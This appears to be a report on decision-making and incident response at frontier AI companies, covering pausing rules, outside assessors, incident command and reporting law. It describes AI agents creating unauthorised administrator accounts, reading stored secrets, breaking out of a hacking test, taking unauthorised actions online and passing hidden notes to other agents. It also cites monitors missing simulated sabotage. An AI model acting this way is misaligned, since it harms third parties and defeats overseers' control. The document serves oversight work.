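A majority vote also treats missing a dangerous model and pausing a safe one as equally bad. Suppose the five members are each right 70% of the time about dangerous and safe models alike, and the company pauses whenever at least one of them wants to. It would then catch 99.8% of dangerous models but also pause 83% of safe ones. This rule could be acceptable for a one-hour halt while someone checks, but it would be a poor one for cancelling a release.

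Some experiments support having people write down their views first. In the Delphi method, people give anonymous written estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Most of the tasks were forecasts or questions of fact, which are simpler than deciding what to do about a model.

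Groups do better when they exchange facts before preferences, so executives should discuss what they know before they reveal their votes. Each could first take ten minutes to write down how likely they think serious harm is, what they would do, and any fact that others may not know. Someone other than the chief executive would then circulate only the facts. After discussing them, the executives would revise their judgements and all reveal them at the same time.

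### The leader speaking last or leaving the room

Experiments partly support the advice that leaders should speak last. But the directive leaders in Flowers's and Leana's groupthink experiments also discouraged discussion in other ways, so those studies do not isolate the effect of speaking last.

The evidence for having the leader leave the room is mostly anecdotal, and the main example is Kennedy's absence from some ExComm meetings. A leader who leaves cannot hear the facts or ask about them, and the most senior person who stays may take over. Neither leaving the room nor speaking last hides a preference that everyone already knows. If a chief executive has promised investors an October launch, the staff will remember that promise even if the chief executive speaks last at a September meeting. The leader could instead say what evidence would justify missing the date.

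### Testing whether decision makers understand

People can listen to a good debate and still not understand what they are approving. This risk grows as AI systems write more of the safety documents, since a well-written document no longer proves that any person understood the problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision makers should have to demonstrate their understanding.

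The decision maker would write a statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each of these, the person has to show five abilities. In a decision about restarting a hacking test, they might look like this:

| Ability | What the chief executive might have to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the evidence supports the claim that the test is safe |
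| Explain | Describe the argument in plain words, without help from an AI system |
| Predict | Say what would happen if the monitors failed overnight |
| Challenge | Give a plausible reason why the argument might be wrong |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change if that reason were correct |

Executives can rely on specialists for parts of a decision they do not understand, but they have to say so and explain why the trust is justified. They also keep a record of what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they have to learn it, justify relying on somebody else, or decline to decide. A vague feeling of unease is a reason to look for a hidden problem.

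Four people tried the method for 12 weeks by playing roles at an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team could not make a convincing case for using the agent as first planned, so it added controls and changed the decision to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. It also designed tests of the decision maker's understanding, but did not try them on anyone. Nobody yet knows whether people who pass such tests make better decisions.

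Barrett and colleagues also leave open how long a chain of trust can be. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on engineers. If the engineers are wrong, everyone above them could give a clear and confident explanation that repeats their error.

Saunders sets a higher standard for the decision itself. Decision makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can and include people who have no financial interest in the result. Saunders would not rely only on people who built the system, even those who worked on its safety, because they struggle to think critically about its dangers. Independent reviewers should check the case for going ahead. Because estimates of the benefits and harms may be wrong, benefits only 1.1 times the harms are not enough to justify going ahead, though ten times might be.

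This margin would have reversed the choice in some of the earlier examples, where the stopping rule required only a small advantage to justify release. It protects outsiders from optimistic estimates, but it could also block a model that would help defenders fix dangerous flaws. Saunders's principles draw on experience and the history of the atomic bomb, and nobody has tested them. The advice to include someone without a stake is the easiest to follow in a crisis, if the company has chosen that person beforehand.

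### OpenAI's outside assessors

Outside assessors, who do not own shares in the company, could provide sincere disagreement. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
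| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors' access is real but narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised outsiders in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation,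 which could discourage employees who have something worrying to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The rules also restrict what evaluators can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, the models outsiders know least about, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

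Transluce's private channel to OpenAI's board may matter more to a decision group than its public reports. Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended on the chief executive and a few worried executives for such information. However, the published terms don't give any assessor the power to stop a run or the right to attend an emergency meeting. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant more access, so assessors who hope to return have some reason to avoid confronting the company.

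GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalation. A pilot of six weeks or four months falls short of that. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The first test will be whether OpenAI changes or delays something because of what an assessor found.

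### What fits in an hour, a day or a week

The table ranks the procedures from best to least supported. The order is a judgement, because the experiments used different tasks and measured different things.

| Procedure | Evidence | One hour | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include sincere dissenters | Several experiments, including one with managers | Yes, if they are within reach | Yes | Yes |
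| Leader holds back a preference | Experiments on leadership style, mostly with students | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Devil's advocacy | Many experiments; better than no critique | A brief critique | Yes | Yes |
| Write judgements independently | Good for estimates, less tested for choosing actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, in several rounds |
| Dialectical inquiry | Several experiments, but no clear gain over devil's advocacy | No | Yes | Yes |
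| Premortem | A few experiments, mostly on confidence | A short version | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple advocacy | Historical cases | No | Only with a custodian already in place | Yes |
| Test of understanding | One role-play; tests untried | A few spoken questions | A short statement | A fuller statement |
| Embedded assessors | No results yet | Only a phone call | If they already know the system | Yes |
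| Leader leaves the room | Anecdote | No | Possibly | Possibly |

Once staff have contained any damage in progress, a group with an hour to decide could spend 10 minutes writing, 20 minutes going through the facts and 15 minutes hearing the most sceptical person available. That leaves 15 minutes for members to revise their judgements and for the chief executive to decide. With a day, the group could add a premortem and send someone to check the original logs. With a week, it could also prepare a rival plan and get an outside review, but a company that starts looking for a custodian or an independent reviewer on the first day may still be negotiating their access when the week ends.

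## Incident command, authority to stop, and practice

Even the shortest of these discussions takes about an hour, and an agent with stolen passwords can do a lot of damage in that time, so somebody has to be able to stop it before the executives meet. Organisations that run dangerous technology have dealt with this problem for decades, mainly by deciding in advance who may halt the work and who then takes charge.

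### Who can stop an aircraft carrier

In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts went to sea on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. They reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flying if he saw a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might question the decision later but did not punish a sailor for being wrong.

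Rank still mattered, but in 1991 La Porte and Paula Consolini described how authority changed with the pace of work. In quiet periods, orders followed the formal hierarchy. When flying became intense, officers deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, sometimes someone much more junior. In an emergency they had prepared for, such as a fire on deck, everyone switched to a rehearsed script.

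Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe called the second pattern "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They also retell the story of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the officers commended the sailor at a ceremony, which probably did more than a written rule to convince the crew that reporting a mistake was safe.

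The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good habits could make every technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems fail in ways nobody foresees, so people on the spot need freedom to use their judgement. Trouble in these systems also spreads too fast for discussion, so they need strict central control too. Perrow thought no organisation could provide both. Carrier crews seem to manage it by switching between the two. But Nancy Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that some of the organisations in these studies had an easier job than Perrow's examples. Engineers had designed air traffic control, for instance, so that one problem would not set off others. Leveson and colleagues also warned that a decision can be sensible given what one person knows and still be dangerous for the whole system.

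Scott Sagan looked for near misses in the US nuclear forces, which had an excellent accident record, and found many. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he describes how radar operators reported on 28 October 1962 that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came into view. Researchers who picked successful organisations by counting accidents would have included this one and might have praised the habits that nearly failed. The aircraft carriers' record was not always good, since a fire on the USS *Forrestal* killed 134 people in 1967.

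These criticisms weaken the claim that the carriers' habits explain their safety. They matter less to the narrower case for letting juniors stop work, which is that a short stop does far less harm than a disaster. A carrier that stops during a peacetime exercise loses some training time, but an AI company loses computing time and perhaps a few days on a launch, so its managers will be more tempted to punish an engineer who stops a run unnecessarily.

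### How incident command works

Stopping one test is within a junior engineer's reach, but a large incident needs someone to coordinate the response. Fire services in California developed incident command after wildfires in 1970 killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Agencies that came to help each other had used different terms and separate chains of command. The system works roughly like this:

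1. The first officer on the scene takes command and announces it, so that everyone knows who is in charge.
2. The commander sizes up the situation, sets the first objectives and assigns crews to them.
3. As the incident grows, the commander hands over whole functions, such as operations, planning and supplies, but fills only the roles it needs. Each person supervises about three to seven others.
4. A more senior officer who arrives does not automatically take over. If command changes hands, the outgoing commander first briefs the new one, and they tell everyone about the change.
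5. The commander revises the plan at fixed intervals and dissolves roles as the danger passes.

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied how a large Californian fire department used the system. *The Incident Command System* (2001) describes a flexible organisation with a rigid-looking chart. Commanders added roles and moved people between them within minutes. Authority over a problem could pass to a junior firefighter with the right expertise, while the formal chain of command stayed the same. Crews could improvise within limits, as long as everyone shared the same understanding of the fire. When a tactic failed, the commander could "reset" by pulling the crews back and starting again with a new structure.

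The ability to reset may be the most useful part for an AI company, where responders can spend hours repairing a software fault before someone realises that a model caused it. But the study covers one department that was good at its job, and firefighters face enough similar fires to know how a house fire usually develops.

Trauma units face less familiar problems, and their teams change constantly. For *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), Katherine Klein and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at a busy American trauma centre. Each team had three possible leaders: an attending surgeon, a surgical fellow in advanced training, and a more junior resident. The surgeon often let a junior run the treatment and watched from nearby. If the patient got worse or the junior seemed unsure, the surgeon took back control, sometimes with a single question or instruction, and handed it over again once the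 danger had passed. Klein and colleagues argued that this kept patients safe while juniors learned.

Handovers of this kind depend on the senior person seeing the patient. An executive who dials in to an incident call can see much less of the problem than a surgeon at the bedside can see of the patient, and may take control just when the people closest to the problem have begun to understand it.

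### The order Masao Yoshida ignored

Masao Yoshida ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant when a tsunami cut off its power on 11 March 2011. The next evening, workers began pumping seawater into the damaged Unit 1 reactor to cool it. About 20 minutes later, an executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, phoned from the prime minister's office and told Yoshida to stop, because the prime minister had not yet approved the pumping. TEPCO's headquarters agreed. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore the order he was about to hear, then loudly told him over the video link to stop, and the pumping continued.

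Yoshida knew the reactor needed water, while the people giving the order were worried mostly about approval. This is one of the clearest cases for letting local experts decide, but the water helped less than Yoshida hoped. The core had already melted, and later modelling suggested that leaks into other pipes kept almost all of the water from reaching it in the first days. Yoshida had also misjudged Unit 1 the day before. For hours the emergency centre believed a backup cooling system was working, while operators in the control room had reasons to doubt it.

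Being on the site therefore did not guarantee knowing what was happening inside the reactor. The trick with the video link also gave headquarters a false picture, which could have been disastrous if someone there had planned the next step around it. An AI company could avoid the need for such tricks by openly giving the person in charge of an incident the right to keep a dangerous activity stopped, even against an executive's wishes, until someone with named authority approves a restart. This right would not let staff continue a risky test that an executive had told them to end.

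### Checklists and drills

Some of the best evidence on emergency procedures comes from operating theatres. For *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 surgical teams through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. Each team was randomly assigned to handle some crises with a checklist and others from memory. Every team did better with checklists, and overall the teams missed 6% of critical steps with them and 23% without.

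The trial measured whether people followed the right steps, not how many lives they saved, and every crisis in it had a known correct response. Executives could not use a checklist to determine whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. A checklist could still help in the first half hour of an incident, when the useful steps are much the same whatever the model has done: cutting its network access, saving the logs, cancelling the passwords it could reach, and calling the people on the contact list.

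Simply issuing a checklist may achieve little. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after they had to adopt a checklist for routine surgery, and found no significant fall. That was a different kind of checklist, and staff may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

Practice is harder to evaluate. Airlines train crews to speak up and share tasks in emergencies, but Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed 28 studies of such training and could not establish that it made flying safer. Trainees liked it, but its effects on learning and behaviour were mixed. A larger study of American veterans' hospitals is more encouraging. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) found that surgical deaths fell by 18% in 74 hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7% in 34 that had not yet done so. The researchers did not choose the trained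 hospitals at random, so those hospitals may have been improving anyway.

Discussing a drill afterward seems to help teams learn from it. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that structured debriefs improved performance by roughly a quarter. A company that holds an annual exercise and never discusses it is probably wasting most of the effort.

### OpenAI's 30 minutes

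OpenAI introduced its version of the authority to stop in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. Its monitors are meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

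Toyota's factories also stop work unless someone can justify carrying on. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they have not solved the problem before the car leaves that part of the line.

The two periods add up to about an hour. Stopping a research model's output should then take no more than 35 seconds, so almost all the time goes to noticing and judging the problem. If responders had paused the tests 30 minutes after the alert of 19 July, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets. But pausing a run does not remove what its agents have left elsewhere. OpenAI's responders also had to delete 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disable 311 storage areas agents had used for messages.

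The rule's time limit applies only to the most severe alerts, so an alert that someone has put in a lower category can still wait. In a case like the one on 27 June, when staff confirmed that agents were misbehaving and let the test continue, the new standard would require a pause only if the monitor had rated the alert severe enough. It is also unclear who decides if the three teams disagree. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedures as calling for an immediate pause, but OpenAI's own wording is that teams are "expected" to pause, which leaves some room for an exception.

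Staff who have to interrupt an expensive run will feel pressure to call the alarm false at minute 29. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often teams have paused work under the rule, or how many pauses turned out to be unnecessary. Having no unnecessary pauses would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that staff were waiting for certainty before pausing.

On 26 August OpenAI said it was drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, such as agents coordinating across separate runs or getting around another company's security, with a set response for each level of severity. It also promised to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. These were mostly still plans. One of them would automatically end a test if no responder answered the page within a short time. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous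 for severe problems.

By 18 November OpenAI had taken a step in that direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* separates safeguards into those for research, for internal use and for release to customers. The automatic stop for jobs that reach the internet, which 日本時事新聞 reported, belongs to the research stage. It is easy to justify there because training is supposed to take place offline. But when thousands of businesses depend on a model, switching it off without warning could itself cause harm.

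Restarting needs its own rule, as the unexplained restart of 7 July showed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that companies should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

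It may also still be unclear who is in charge when a model breaks into another company. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and such a break-in could fall under either. Responders should not have to work out during the incident which plan applies and who is in charge.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a time limit like OpenAI's. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic committed to prepare procedures for pausing training, responding to a theft of model weights and restricting a released model in an emergency. It also promised exercises to test these procedures, but does not seem to have published any results.

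Anthropic showed in July that it can stop quickly, when it halted its hacking tests. Publicly, it has put more emphasis on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A monitor can flag an action, delay it and alert a person. In one set of trials, 40 simulated attacks were each run ten times. The monitor missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. At OpenAI or any other company, a rule that takes effect only after an alarm can't stop an attack the monitor misses, so staff also need the authority to stop a run when they suspect a problem.

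Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was a bold claim, because two weeks earlier the UK AI Security Institute had told the company that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet.

A company can trust more people to order small stops than large ones, because a mistaken small stop does less damage. An on-call engineer might be able to stop one test without approval, while stopping every copy of a model would require an order from the incident commander. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's whole account. OpenAI is building tools that would stop tests by type of work, agent or task.

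### Deadlines set by law

Companies also have to find time during an incident to work out what they must report.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
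| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European periods start when a company learns that its model was involved. The code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

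A break-in that injures nobody may not count as a critical safety incident in California, though the European rules could require a report within five days. None of these deadlines is short enough to protect a victim whose passwords an agent is using now, so the company should phone the victim without waiting for its lawyers to settle the legal question.

US law does not yet let the federal government order an AI company to shut down a model in this kind of emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from California Democrat Ted Lieu, would change that for companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop the system and cut off users, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate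 response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models broke out during a hacking test. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left. Resolving that dispute could take days during an emergency, so the drafters would do better to settle it now. The power also begins only once an incident has occurred, so a test result like Astra's would not trigger it, however alarming.

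The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July and does not appear to have voted on it. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in 2026, but *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that Congress had essentially no time left to act before the midterm elections. The Senate blocked quick passage of a separate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless they pass first.

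### Practising with other companies

A company that runs safety drills alone will not find out whether it can contact the victim of an incident at night. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations only after OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files. A joint exercise could help companies agree on a way to compare evidence sooner.

American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. It then ran a second exercise and published a guide to sharing information. Participation in CISA's exercises is voluntary, and executives can easily send a deputy. An exercise is most useful to a decision group if the chief executive attends and the organisers hide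 an important fact in a junior participant's notes.

Organisers should also label their messages clearly, given what a test tape did in October 1962.

### One incident, hour by hour

In this invented example, a company has adopted such a plan, and one of its models causes trouble early on Saturday 6 March 2027.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A monitor pages the on-call engineer because an agent in a coding test is using a password nobody gave it | Nobody yet |
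| 02:25 | The engineer can't explain the password, pauses the test and takes command | On-call engineer |
| 02:35 | Working through a checklist, the engineer cuts the agent's network access, saves the logs and cancels every password it could reach. The logs show that it entered a supplier's server at 01:50 | On-call engineer |
| 03:00 | The head of security joins, repeats the facts back to the engineer and takes command. A colleague starts a written record | Head of security |
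| 03:15 | The head of security phones the supplier with the time of the break-in and the password to cancel | Head of security |
| 04:30 | A researcher who studies model behaviour finds that the agent left notes for other agents. All tests of that model stop | Head of security, on the researcher's advice |
| 07:00 | The decision group meets for an hour, and a director from the board's safety committee listens in | Chief executive |
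| 12:00 | The lawyers conclude that the European five-day deadline probably applies, so the first report is due by Thursday 11 March | Head of legal |
| 15:00 | A rested deputy takes command after a briefing, and the head of security goes home to sleep | Head of security |
| Sunday, 14:00 | The research team asks to restart the tests. The head of alignment refuses, because nobody has explained the notes | Head of alignment |

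The engineer did not need the full 30 minutes. If the password had turned out to be a harmless leftover, the company would have lost part of a night's work on one test. Stopping every test of the model two hours later disrupted far more work, so someone more senior made that decision, still without waiting for the chief executive.

By the time the executives met, the agent could do no further harm as far as anyone knew, and the supplier had had almost four hours to protect itself. The executives could therefore spend the hour on questions that only they could settle, such as whether it was safe to keep running a slightly older version of the same model that customers were using. The researcher presented the notes before anyone stated a preference. The chief executive kept the older version available but removed its ability to log in to outside systems.

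The plan could still have failed in several places. If the monitor had missed the password, the response would not have begun until the supplier called, perhaps days later. If the researcher's name had not been on the call list, the head of security might have treated the incident as one stolen password and let the other tests run until Monday.

The plan is most likely to fail at the refusal on Sunday. Suppose the launch is ten days away and the research team appeals to the chief executive, who has the final say. No procedure can take that power away during a crisis, but the plan can require the chief executive to put an order to restart in writing, with reasons, and send it to the board's safety committee before the tests resume.
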